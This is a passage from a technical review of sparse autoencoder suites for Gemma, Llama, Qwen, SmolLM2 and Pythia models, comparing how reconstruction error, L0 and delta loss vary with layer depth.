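Two layers trained with the same $\lambda$ therefore end up at points where their error curves are equally steep, but their L0 and error can both differ.

Comparing SAEs at the same sparsity penalty can hide part of the difference in error between layers. Suppose the error at an L0 of $L$ is $E(L) = A/\sqrt{L}$, and $A$ is twice as large at a late layer as at an early one. The late layer then has twice the error at any given L0. With the same $\lambda$, however, the late SAE's error is only 59% higher, because it also uses 59% more latents.

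### Reading a matched comparison

Google stores the SAEs on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in folders named after their average L0. One view of the *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* collection lists the SAEs with 16,384 latents for layer 2, and another lists those for layer 10.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Sparsest | Second | Third | Fourth | Densest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 24 | 53 | 141 or 142 | 304 |
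| 10 | 21 | 39 | 77 | 166 | 395 |

To compare these layers, a researcher would measure the FVU of all ten SAEs on the same tokens and plot it against L0, with one curve per layer. The vertical gap between the curves at a given L0 measures how much harder one layer is to reconstruct with that number of active latents. Layer 2 has an SAE with an L0 of 53, but for layer 10 the researcher would have to estimate the error at that L0 by interpolating between the SAEs at 39 and 77. On a logarithmic L0 axis, 53 lies 45% of the way from 39 to 77.

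The horizontal gap between the curves is the number of extra active latents that the harder layer needs to reach the same error. Both layers have SAEs on either side of any L0 between 21 and 304, so they can be compared in that range without extrapolation. If the curves cross, which layer is harder depends on the L0 chosen. *SAEBench* recommends testing new SAE methods at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, because many of its scores correlate strongly with sparsity.

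SAEs compared across layers also have to be the same width, because a wider SAE reconstructs better at the same L0. Lieberum and colleagues showed this at one middle layer of each model, using SAEs with up to about 524,000 latents.

The default SAEs do not have matched L0 across layers. According to the model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the "canonical" SAE at each layer is the one whose L0 is closest to 100. At layer 2, 141 is closer to 100 than 53 is, so the canonical SAE is the denser one, which Neuronpedia displays as *gemma-2-2b · 2-gemmascope-res-16k*. At layer 5, Neuronpedia displays an SAE with an L0 of 68. In a plot of canonical SAEs, L0 would therefore fall by about half between layers 2 and 5, and some of the resulting rise in error would come from the selection rule.

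### How L0 changes at one penalty setting

The folder names do not include $\lambda$, but both layers in the table have five sparsity levels. If the same five values of $\lambda$ produced them at both layers, then SAEs in the same column share a value, and L0 is between 17% and 63% higher at layer 10 than at layer 2 for every $\lambda$.

Deeper in the model, the direction reverses. For SAEs with 65,536 latents, Google lists L0 values of 21, 38, 69, 128 and 244 at layer 16. At layer 18, the values on Hugging Face are 21, 36, 64, 116 (or 117) and 216. The lowest value is the same at both layers, and the other four are 5% to 11% lower at layer 18.

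The middle sparsity level gives a longer series for the SAEs with 16,384 latents. For layers 2 and 10, the complete lists confirm which SAE is third. For the other layers, the table uses the SAE nearest an L0 of 100, on the assumption that it is also the third. This assumption fits well at layer 19, where a denser SAE, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 19-gemmascope-res-16k__l0-137*, has about the L0 expected of the fourth.

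| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | L0 in folder name | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | Hugging Face |
| 5 | 68 | Neuronpedia |
| 10 | 77 | Google |
| 14 | 84 | Neuronpedia |
| 15 | 78 | Neuronpedia |
| 16 | 78 | Neuronpedia |
| 19 | 73 | Neuronpedia |
| 20 | 71 | Google |

L0 rises by more than 50% up to layer 14 and then declines. It also rises and falls in GPT-2 small, but peaks about three quarters of the way through that model, compared with a little over halfway in Gemma. Growing activation norms cannot explain the rise in Gemma, because the rescaling removes that growth. Changes in $r$ might contribute to either the rise or the fall. If they don't, and the assumption about shared coefficients is right, L0 is higher in the middle layers because more latents there reduce the error by enough to outweigh the penalty.

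### What the multi-layer curves show

Lieberum and colleagues plot fidelity against L0 at all three sites for layers spaced roughly evenly through the 2B and 9B models. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models, and they do not identify a best or worst layer in the text. They report the values only as points on the plots, so getting exact values of delta loss by layer requires running the SAEs again.

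A smooth curve can still rise or fall a long way over 26 or 42 layers, but the description suggests that no plotted layer stands out sharply from its neighbors the way layer 3 does in Bloom's loss figures for GPT-2 small.

In the text, Lieberum and colleagues give details on how the three sites differ only for the middle layers, where residual-stream SAEs have a higher delta loss than attention or MLP SAEs of similar FVU. They add that replacing the entire residual stream with its mean does far more damage than replacing a single layer's output with its mean. A plot of delta loss against layer should therefore use SAEs from only one site.

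### Two layers of Gemma 2 9B at nearly equal L0

*SAEBench* trained its own SAEs at only one layer per model, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, so those SAEs cannot show how the measurements vary with depth. It also evaluated Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia publishes the benchmark's core measurements for individual SAEs. Neuronpedia's *GEMMA-2-9B · 9-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* and *GEMMA-2-9B · 31-GEMMASCOPE-RES-16K* have similar L0, so readers can fairly closely compare layers a quarter and three quarters of the way through the model.

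| Measure | Layer 9 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 105.3 | 117.6 |
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Average length of activation | 124 | 444 |
| Average length of reconstruction | 115 | 424 |
| Original loss | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Spliced loss | 2.83 | 2.92 |
| Loss with activations set to zero | 12.44 | 12.44 |
| KL divergence | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Explained variance is nearly the same at the two layers. The later SAE has 12% more active latents, so its explained variance would probably be slightly lower at equal L0, but the difference between the layers would still be small. Delta loss is about four times as high at layer 31 (0.12 nats, compared with 0.03). Because the losses are given to only two decimals, the true ratio could be anywhere from just under three to more than six. The KL divergence, which measures how much the spliced model's predictions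 differ from the original model's, also rises almost fourfold.

At the corresponding depths in GPT-2 small, layers 3 and 9, the unexplained variance of Bloom's SAEs grows from 3.03% to 7.95% even though L0 nearly triples, while the spliced loss falls slightly. In Gemma 2 9B, the error stays level and the loss rises. The GPT-2 small finding that later layers are harder to reconstruct therefore does not hold for this pair of layers in Gemma 2 9B, although reconstruction could still be worse somewhere between them. Neuronpedia's default SAE for layer 20 can't show whether it is, because *gemma-2-9b · 20-gemmascope-res-16k* gives its L0 as only 68.

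The activations at layer 31 are 3.6 times as long as those at layer 9. Without rescaling, a given $\lambda$ would have been about 13 times weaker at layer 31, and the SAE there would have had a much higher L0.

Cosine similarity, which like the uncentred score of explained variance does not subtract the mean, is higher at layer 31. A cosine of 0.93 leaves at least $1 - 0.93^2$, or about 14%, of an activation's squared length unreconstructed, compared with about 10% for a cosine of 0.95. Cosine similarity alone might suggest that reconstruction improves with depth, but the centred score shows almost no change.

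The reconstructions are 7% and 5% shorter than the activations because they point in slightly wrong directions, not because of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. When a reconstruction's direction is slightly off, the length that minimises squared error is the activation's length times the cosine between them. The cosines here are 0.93 and 0.95, so the best lengths are 93% and 95% of the original, which match the measured ratios. A separate bias measure on Neuronpedia, which equals 1 when rescaling the reconstruction would not reduce the error, is 1.00 for both SAEs. Shrinkage therefore does not contribute to the errors of these SAEs, although it was a possible cause of the larger errors in late layers of GPT-2 small.

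Loss recovered shows little of the difference in delta loss. Neuronpedia's scores for the two layers are 1.00 and 0.99. The loss with activations set to zero is 12.44 at both layers, and Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists the same value for the smaller model. Guessing at random among Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens would give nearly the same loss, about 12.45.

### Gemma Scope 2: training towards a target L0

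McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a larger suite for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia's *gemma-3-1b* dates the release to December 2025. The suite covers every layer of all five models and again rescales activations to unit mean squared norm, but it replaces the fixed price per latent with a penalty on missing a target. For a target $L_0^\star$, the loss is

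$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2,$$

where $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. If there are too many, the penalty pushes the number down. If there are too few, it pushes the number up, which the penalty in Gemma Scope never does.

With $L$ active latents, the slope of the new penalty is

$$4\lambda\left(\frac{L}{L_0^\star} - 1\right).$$

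The paper says this slope roughly equals the old penalty's slope, $\lambda$, when L0 is about twice the target. With the formula as printed, the slopes are equal at 1.25 times the target, and the new slope is four times as steep as the old one at twice the target. The constant is therefore worth checking before reimplementing the loss.

Training stops changing L0 when the penalty's slope matches the benefit of another latent. If one more latent would reduce the squared error by $s$, this happens at

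$$L = L_0^\star\left(1 + \frac{s}{4\lambda}\right).$$

The measured L0 should therefore settle slightly above the target, and further above it at layers where extra latents are more useful. A large $\lambda$ makes this gap small. McDougall and colleagues don't give the value of $\lambda$, so we can't use the formula to work out how much L0 still differs between layers.

It is also unclear whether the penalty applies to each token's L0 or to the average L0 across tokens. If it applies to each token separately, as the notation suggests, it discourages differences in L0 between tokens as well as a wrong average, which would make these SAEs behave more like TopK SAEs. But the paper's stated aim is a particular *expected* sparsity, which would require controlling only the average.

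### The frequency penalty and the Matryoshka loss

A second penalty acts on latents that fire too often. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so the approximate gradients that JumpReLU training uses for L0 also work for frequency. With a strong version of this penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens in a test on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The first Gemma Scope had no such penalty, and its SAEs at layer 20 of the 9B model include a cluster of latents that fire very often.

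McDougall and colleagues also used a Matryoshka loss, which trains several nested parts of the dictionary, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. The latents that matter most for reconstruction therefore tend to come first. On the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, early latents fire much more often than later ones, although the order is not strict.

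In *SAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, do slightly worse than other types on reconstruction measures, though they separate concepts better. The errors of Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 therefore differ because of the training method as well as the language model. If the nested reconstructions increase the error more at some layers than at others, they will also change the shape of Gemma Scope 2's error curve.

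### Does the target stay the same at every layer?

The paper's overview lists sparsity targets of 10 and 100 for the SAEs that cover every layer, which have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. Four layers in each model, between 25% and 85% of the way through, have SAEs in more widths, with targets of 10, 50 and 150. In the largest model, these four layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53.

The model card for the instruction-tuned 4B model, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives ranges for L0 instead of single targets: 10 to 20 for "small", 30 to 60 for "medium" and 60 to 150 for "large". It refers users to each SAE's configuration file for the exact L0. Neither the paper nor the card states whether the target changes with layer within a range. The target could double from 10 to 20 across the layers and every SAE would still be labelled "small". Researchers who compare layers therefore need to check the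 configuration files, even when the labels are the same.

If the L0 target is the same at every layer, Gemma Scope 2 largely removes the rise and fall of L0 seen in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. A constant L0 also fixes the mean firing frequency, which is about 0.61% for an L0 of 100 and 16,384 latents. The frequency penalty removes differences between layers in how many latents fire on more than 10% of tokens. Differences in reconstruction error become easier to see because they are no longer mixed with large differences in L0. Delta loss, the share of dead latents and the distribution of firing frequencies below 10% can also still vary by layer.

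Only two sparsity levels, with L0 values of about 10 and 100, cover every layer, so each error curve has two points per width. This is enough to compare layers at those two levels, but there is little information about the error between them. The four selected layers allow a fuller comparison.

### Results by depth in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues report few evaluation results by layer. They plot error against L0 for residual-stream SAEs on Gemma 3 1B and discuss the trade-off at the middle of the models. They again find a higher delta loss on the residual stream than at the other two sites, with roughly equal FVU. They also plot firing frequencies at several depths and model sizes. Most latents fire rarely, with a long tail of more frequent ones, but they do not compare depths in the text.

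McDougall and colleagues describe variation with depth most clearly for models that cover several layers at once. They trained many of these models with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch and so fixes the total number active. The layers could share this total unevenly, and the number of active latents rose through the network, then dropped near the end.

This resembles the pattern in the Gemma 2 folder names, and it appears even though each layer's activations have the same mean squared norm. But some of the multi-layer models reconstruct MLP outputs instead of the residual stream, and their latents can each contribute to several layers. The paper gives no counts by layer, so only the general shape can be compared.

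### When the controller misses its target

A suite can miss its target L0. The *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a small third-party project on Hugging Face, adjusts $\lambda$ during training to bring every layer of a newer Gemma model to an L0 of 500. It publishes the reconstruction error, L0 and share of dead latents for each of the nine completed layers.

Layers 0, 1 and 2 finished with an L0 between 493 and 518, close to the target. They explained 91%, 88% and 94% of the variance. About a third of the latents at layer 2 were dead, compared with none at layers 0 and 1. Layers 4 to 8 explained more than 96% of the variance, but their higher L0, from 806 to 1,151, could alone account for the improvement. Training became unstable at layer 3 and ended with an L0 of 11,375, more than seven times the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

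Five of the nine layers, including layer 8 (L0 of 1,151), ended with $\lambda$ at exactly 0.005. This suggests the controller had reached an upper limit and could not strengthen the penalty further.

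## Llama Scope and SmolLM2: the same number of active latents at each layer

Gemma Scope 2 uses a penalty to push L0 towards a target. With TopK, the researcher sets L0 directly through $k$, so using the same $k$ at every layer keeps L0 constant across layers for any language model. Any effect of depth has to appear in the other measures, mainly reconstruction error and delta loss.

TopK also keeps growing activation norms from changing which SAE is best. Larger norms still increase the squared error, but the main training loss has no sparsity penalty to balance against it.

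When every layer has the same number of active latents, the full difference in error between layers is visible. A shared penalty coefficient hides part of that difference, because the layer that is harder to reconstruct gets more active latents, which lowers its error. But a suite with a single $k$ measures each layer at only one L0, so it can't show whether the order of the layers would change at another.

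### Llama Scope

He, Shu and colleagues released Llama Scope in October 2024. It has 256 SAEs, one for each combination of 32 layers, four sites and two widths. The sites are the residual stream after the block, the attention output, the MLP output, and the MLP's input paired with its output. SAEs of the last type, called transcoders, predict the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing their own input. The widths are 32,768 and 131,072 latents, which are 8 and 32 times the dimension of the residual stream, and $k$ is 50 throughout.

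In Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues change TopK to rank each latent by its activation times the length of its decoder column, instead of by its activation alone. A latent adds its activation times its decoder column to the reconstruction, so a small activation with a long column can contribute more than a large activation with a short one.

Llama Scope plots explained variance and delta loss for every layer and gives more detailed curves for layers 7, 15 and 23, which lie a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through the model. At layer 15, splicing in the wide SAE raises the model's loss by 0.162 nats, an 18% increase in perplexity.

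The threshold that replaces the strict top 50 after training can reduce the error without changing the average L0. Suppose the correct activations are 5, 4 and 3 on one token, and 4 and 1 on another, all in perpendicular directions. With $k = 2$, the SAE drops the 3 on the first token and keeps both latents on the second, so the total squared error is 9. A threshold of 2 keeps all three latents on the first token and only the 4 on the second, which reduces the error to 1. The average is two latents per token in both cases.

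The L0 curve is therefore flat only on average. The number of active latents can vary more between tokens at some layers than at others, and the average may differ from 50 on text unlike the sample used to set the threshold. Neuronpedia lists the released SAE for layer 4 as a JumpReLU SAE, although it was trained with TopK.

He, Shu and colleagues tested the SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B without retraining them. Only those at layer 31, the last layer, degraded. The residual stream there feeds into the final normalisation and the next-token prediction, so instruction tuning may change it more than it changes earlier layers. Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 2 9B and found that SAEs from the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the tuned model. But they trained SAEs on the tuned model only at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, so their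 test doesn't cover the last layers.

### One large direction can hide the rest of the error

Llama Scope computes explained variance without subtracting the mean activation, which can raise the score at layers with a large mean. Massive activations can also affect the score, even when the mean is subtracted. These are unusually large values that language models often produce in a few coordinates at a few token positions, especially the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that they can put nearly all the variance of the residual stream into its first principal component.

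If $w_1$ is that direction's share of the variance, the total error splits into

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs in their experiments reconstruct the first direction almost perfectly, so the reported FVU is close to $(1 - w_1)$ times the FVU of the other directions. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained.

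In Llama 3.1 8B, the first direction holds about 97% of the variance after the middle block, but its share drops to 3% when Delisle and Tan leave out the first position of each text. An SAE that missed 30% of the variance outside that direction would score about 99% with the first position included and about 71% without it. Llama Scope's score could be inflated in the same way if the calculation includes the first position and averages over tokens before dividing. If the calculation divides for each token before averaging, the first position has little effect because it is only one of hundreds.

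The inflation can also distort how reconstruction error appears to vary with layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the first direction holds much less of the variance at the final layer than in the middle layers. An SAE suite that missed the same share of the remaining variance at every layer would therefore appear to reconstruct worse at the final layer. Leaving out the first position doesn't always solve this, since in Qwen 2.5 7B the first direction still holds 99.7% of the variance when that position is excluded.

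### The residual stream and single sublayers

In Llama Scope, residual stream SAEs generally perform better than those at other sites, but in the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 suites they have the highest delta loss.

Part of the conflict could come from how explained variance is defined. The residual stream carries a massive activation forward through many layers, while most single sublayers don't add anything that large. Llama Scope's uncentred score may therefore be biased towards the residual stream. But the definition cannot explain why the projects also disagree on delta loss, which both measure as the rise in the language model's cross-entropy.

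Normalisation doesn't explain it either. Gemma Scope folds its rescaling constant back into the SAE's weights after training, and the best TopK SAE doesn't depend on the scale of its input. L0 is also comparable between sites, because Llama Scope fixes it at 50 and Gemma Scope plots loss against it.

The two projects' sites differ only for attention. Both take the residual stream after the block. For MLPs, Lieberum and colleagues take the output after an extra normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies before adding it to the stream. Llama has no such step, so in both models the MLP SAE reconstructs the vector that is added to the stream. For attention, Lieberum and colleagues take the outputs of the separate heads, before a final matrix combines them. An error in a direction that this matrix shrinks counts fully towards FVU but has little effect on the rest of the model, so the choice of site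 might lower the delta loss of Gemma's attention SAEs.

The residual-stream result for Llama is surprising because an MLP's output is only a small part of the stream. Suppose the output has a tenth of the stream's variance. An MLP SAE with an FVU of 0.3 then adds an error equal to 3% of the stream's variance. If damage depended only on the size of the error, a residual-stream SAE would need an FVU of 0.03 to do as little damage.

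Some reconstruction errors may do much more damage than others of the same size. Early MLPs write the massive activations that later attention layers rely on, and Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which removing individual weights from those MLPs severely degraded a model. An MLP SAE that reconstructs such an output badly could do similar damage. The effect might be stronger in Llama 3.1 8B, where the first direction holds 97% of the variance in the middle layer, than in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where it holds 78% and 70%. Comparing the sites layer by layer would test this conjecture, because the damage should be concentrated in the few MLPs that write massive activations.

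The ranking of sites so far seems specific to each suite, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a third ordering. It covers every layer of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B with JumpReLU SAEs trained towards a target L0. On the 1.7B model, residual-stream and MLP SAEs tend to preserve the model's performance better than attention SAEs. The paper uses the centred score and the same definition of delta loss as Gemma Scope, but takes the attention output after the final matrix. That difference could help explain why attention does worse, though the language model and the training differ too.

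### SmolLM2: a jump at layer 11

The *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite*, released by one individual in 2026, reports explained variance for all 30 layers of the model. The average is 94.9%, and no layer has dead latents. Training used an auxiliary loss throughout to revive dead latents.

| Layer | Explained variance | Unexplained | L0 | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 45.8 | 4,751 |
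| 2 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 44.4 | 4,501 |
| 6 | 93.0% | 7.0% | 45.7 | 3,751 |
| 10 | 94.0% | 6.0% | 43.1 | 4,751 |
| 11 | 98.9% | 1.1% | 48.0 | 2,251 |
| 16 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 48.3 | 2,251 |
| 22 | 95.1% | 4.9% | 46.1 | 2,501 |
| 26 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 46.5 | 3,501 |
| 29 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 44.8 | 3,251 |

Explained variance declines slightly over the first ten layers, jumps at layer 11 and then falls at almost every layer after that. Layers 11 to 20 all score higher than any of the first eleven layers. The jump is the largest change between any two neighbouring layers, but a straight line fitted to the curve would slope down and hide it.

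Some of the final drop may occur because the last three SAEs did not finish training. Even without them, the unexplained share grows eightfold between layers 11 and 26.

Differences in L0 can't explain the 82% drop in error from layer 10 to layer 11. Layer 11 has 11% more active latents, which would reduce the error by about 5% if error fell with the square root of L0. Longer training isn't the cause either, since the layer-11 SAE was trained for less than half as many steps as its neighbour. The only hardware change in the sweep came at layer 5.

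A massive activation could produce the drop in error at layer 11. If everything else at layer 11 were as hard to reconstruct as at layer 10, a new direction holding 82% of the variance would cut the reported error from 6.0% to 1.1%. Later blocks would then add ordinary variance, so that direction's share would shrink and the error would gradually rise. If the suite measures variance without subtracting the mean, a large mean activation appearing at layer 11 would have the same effect.

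The model card gives no formula for explained variance and doesn't specify whether the first token is included, so it's unclear whether massive activations cause the jump at layer 11. Massive activations usually come from early MLPs, and layer 11 is more than a third of the way through this model, so its activations may really become easier to reconstruct there. Anyone could check this with the public weights by subtracting the mean, leaving out the first position and measuring the error outside the largest direction.

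The card also reports an average L0 of 50.10 at layer 5, which is impossible for an SAE that keeps at most 50 latents per token. Training began with a looser sparsity limit that gradually tightened, and the logged average may include some of those early steps. The excess is too small to affect the curve. More importantly, the suite has no measurements of delta loss. In GPT-2 small, error and loss change differently with depth, so the high scores at layers 11 to 20 don't guarantee that splicing in those SAEs raises the model's loss only slightly.

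### Gemma 2 at a fixed L0

Fixed-L0 results also exist for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, by participants in the MATS research training programme, lists explained variance for every layer of both models except the last. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and was trained on 750 million tokens. The SAEs use BatchTopK, with an average L0 of 40 for the 2B model and 60 for the 9B model.

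In Gemma 2 9B, explained variance falls from 94.2% at layer 0 to 68.5% at layer 20, recovers to 76.6% at layer 31, then drops to 70.4% at layer 39. Layers 9 and 31 have nearly equal scores (77.5% and 76.6%), as they did in Gemma Scope's SAEs, but reconstruction gets much worse between them. The unexplained share rises from 22.5% at layer 9 to 31.5% at layer 20.

The smaller model has a similar curve, and its low point matches the high point of L0 in Gemma Scope. The table compares the two suites. The L0 values come from Gemma Scope's file names and rest on the assumption that the SAEs share one penalty coefficient.

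| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | L0 in Gemma Scope | Explained variance at an L0 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 68 | 79.6% |
| 10 | 77 | 74.5% |
| 14 | 84 | 71.9% |
| 15 | 78 | 75.7% |
| 16 | 78 | 74.3% |
| 19 | 73 | 76.7% |
| 20 | 71 | 76.1% |

With small exceptions, the layers where a fixed penalty leads to more active latents are also those where a fixed number of latents explains less variance. After layer 14, L0 drops suddenly in the fixed-penalty suite, and explained variance jumps by almost four percentage points in the other. The suites agree despite different training methods and text, so the middle of Gemma 2 2B is probably harder to reconstruct.

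The size of the change also roughly fits. Suppose the error at an L0 of $L$ is $A/\sqrt{L}$, where $A$ is larger at layers that are harder to reconstruct. With a fixed sparsity penalty, L0 is then proportional to $A^{2/3}$. The unexplained share at layer 14 is 1.77 times that at layer 2, so layer 14 should have 46% more active latents. In Gemma Scope the difference is 58%.

The post includes two SAEs per layer for this model. The second version switches from squared to unsquared error partway through training. Their scores differ by less than one percentage point at every layer except layer 2, where they differ by less than two. The jump between layers 14 and 15 appears in both versions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run.

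Massive activations probably don't inflate these scores much. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounts for 78% of the variance in the middle layer of the 2B model and 70% in the 9B model. If that direction counted at full weight, an SAE that reconstructed it perfectly would score at least that much. The actual scores in the middle of the two models are about 72% and 69%, both lower. The comparison is approximate because the texts differ, but the metric doesn't seem to be causing the low points.

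These SAEs use a Matryoshka loss, which usually makes reconstruction slightly worse, and according to the post, their settings were not heavily tuned. The absolute scores are therefore a poor guide to the best scores an SAE could reach. The curve's shape is more reliable because the SAEs at every layer had the same settings and amount of training.

### Qwen models

On Qwen3 1.7B, He, Wang and colleagues again find that the trend reverses across layers. Residual-stream SAEs preserve most of the model's performance in the first two layers and much less in layers 2 to 4, then gradually improve through layer 27. Their delta loss is worst near the start of the model, whereas in GPT-2 small it is worst at the end.

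They suggest that layers 2 to 4 form a transitional stage in which features mix more strongly, and cite the same pattern in the MLP SAEs as support. Explained variance stays high throughout the network, so the extra damage in those layers is not obvious from the reconstruction scores. Doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 generally improves delta loss but has little effect on explained variance averaged over layers.

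This combination would be expected if a few very large values dominated the variance. The score would then stay near its ceiling however badly the rest of the activation was reconstructed, but those errors would still affect the model's loss. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives some reason to suspect this. The Qwen Team removed activations of extreme length before training, and found them most often in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token. The team used the base models, though, while He, Wang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions.

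*Qwen-Scope* is a large set of fixed-$k$ suites covering every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. For the five dense models, both values of $k$ come at the same width, so a researcher could check whether the layers rank differently at the two levels of sparsity. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their SAEs have 32,768 latents at a $k$ of 50 and 131,072 at a $k$ of 100, so sparsity and width change together. *Qwen-Scope* numbers the layers from 1, unlike the Llama and Gemma suites. Most of the report covers applications such as steering a model's output.

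### Two suites outside language

Researchers have also trained fixed-$k$ suites on transformers that process biological and medical data. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) covers autoencoders at ten points in a model of patient records, each with 3,072 latents and a $k$ of 16. Explained variance is almost 100% at the input, falls to its lowest at layer 6 and partly recovers by the output. The same U-shape appears on two separate collections of records.

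*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers all 18 layers of Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, using SAEs with 4,608 latents and a $k$ of 32. Explained variance peaks at about 85% at layers 3 and 4, then declines to 76.8% at the last layer, apart from a brief recovery at layers 10 and 11. Each SAE trained on only a million positions, so longer training might narrow the gap between layers. L0 is fixed in both suites, but the hardest layer to reconstruct is the last one in Geneformer and just past the middle of the model in the other suite.

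## One dictionary shared by several layers

In the per-layer suites, each SAE is trained separately from its own random starting weights, so some of the difference between two layers could come from the training and not from the activations. A single SAE that reconstructs every layer rules this out, because the latents, width, seed and training run are the same at every depth. If its error varies with layer in the same way as a suite's, separate training runs are not the cause of the variation.

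### Pooling every layer

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) trains one SAE on the residual stream vectors after every block, treating each vector as a separate example. Pythia-70m has six blocks, so each token supplies six examples. The SAE doesn't receive the layer number and uses the same encoder and decoder for all six layers. It uses TopK with $k = 32$, which fixes L0 at every layer.

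Since activations grow with depth, a plain squared error would make training concentrate on the late layers. Lawson and colleagues therefore standardise the activation vectors to zero mean and unit variance before encoding them, and train on FVU instead of squared error.

These SAEs were trained on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each SAE has 64 latents per residual stream dimension. Most were trained on a billion tokens, but the Gemma SAE improved more slowly and was trained on about 2.5 billion.

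Averaged over layers, FVU is between 8% and 11% for the Pythia models, and delta loss is between 0.40 and 0.57 nats. Llama has the largest FVU of all eight models (30%) but the smallest delta loss (0.35 nats). For GPT-2 small, the average delta loss is 0.76 nats, nearly three times that of the worst layer in Bloom's suite. But this average includes the output of the last block, which Bloom's suite leaves out.

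### Results by layer in Pythia-70m

To test whether sharing makes reconstruction worse, Lawson and colleagues also trained a separate SAE of the same width on each layer of the smaller Pythia models. They give exact figures for the first five layers of Pythia-70m. The fourth column of the table gives the average error when the SAEs trained on the other four layers reconstruct a given layer's activations.

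| Layer | FVU, own SAE | FVU, shared SAE | FVU, other layers' SAEs | Delta loss, own SAE | Delta loss, shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 63% | 0.182 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 10.1% | 11.2% | 54% | 0.254 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 10.2% | 12.1% | 50% | 0.542 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 10.4% | 52% | 0.499 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 13.6% | 13.7% | 60% | 0.369 | 0.432 |

The five layers rank in the same order with the shared SAE as with the separate SAEs, by both FVU and delta loss, so the differences between layers are unlikely to come from training the SAEs separately. With both kinds of SAE, layer 4 has the largest FVU but layer 2 has the largest delta loss, so separate training doesn't explain this mismatch either.

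The shared SAE's average error over these layers is about 9% higher than that of the separate SAEs, and its delta loss is 7% higher. These increases are small given that the shared SAE has one fifth as many latents as the five separate SAEs combined.

An SAE trained on only one layer reconstructs other layers much less accurately. Even on a neighbouring layer, its FVU is between 30% and 47%, roughly three to five times that of an SAE trained on that layer. The shared SAE reconstructs all five layers well because it was trained on all of them.

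Lawson and colleagues leave the last layer out of this comparison because its activations represent the next-token prediction and could distort the comparison. Its figures can be estimated from the published averages over all six layers, which for the shared SAE are an FVU of 9.7% and a delta loss of 0.565 nats. If these averages and the figures for the other five layers come from the same SAE and comparable text, the last layer must have an FVU of about 4% and a delta loss of about 1.4 nats. That FVU would be the lowest of any layer, but the delta loss would be more than twice the next highest.

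In Pythia-410m, the errors change sharply between the separate SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5. The jump resembles the one at layer 11 of SmolLM2, so neighbouring layers can differ a lot even in a carefully controlled suite.

### How many layers a latent covers

Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay active at later ones, since each block only adds to the residual stream. To test this, they measured how each latent's total activation is distributed over layers. If $L$ is the layer number and $J$ the latent, their measure is

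$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)} .$$

The ratio is 0% if every latent is active at only one layer, and 100% if all latents have the same average layer. Over 10 million tokens, it ranges from 54% to 88% and tends to be higher for larger models, so most latents are active at several layers.

At a single token, a latent's variance over layers is only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. A latent may be active at layer 2 on one token and at layer 4 on another, but it is usually active at only one layer on any given token.

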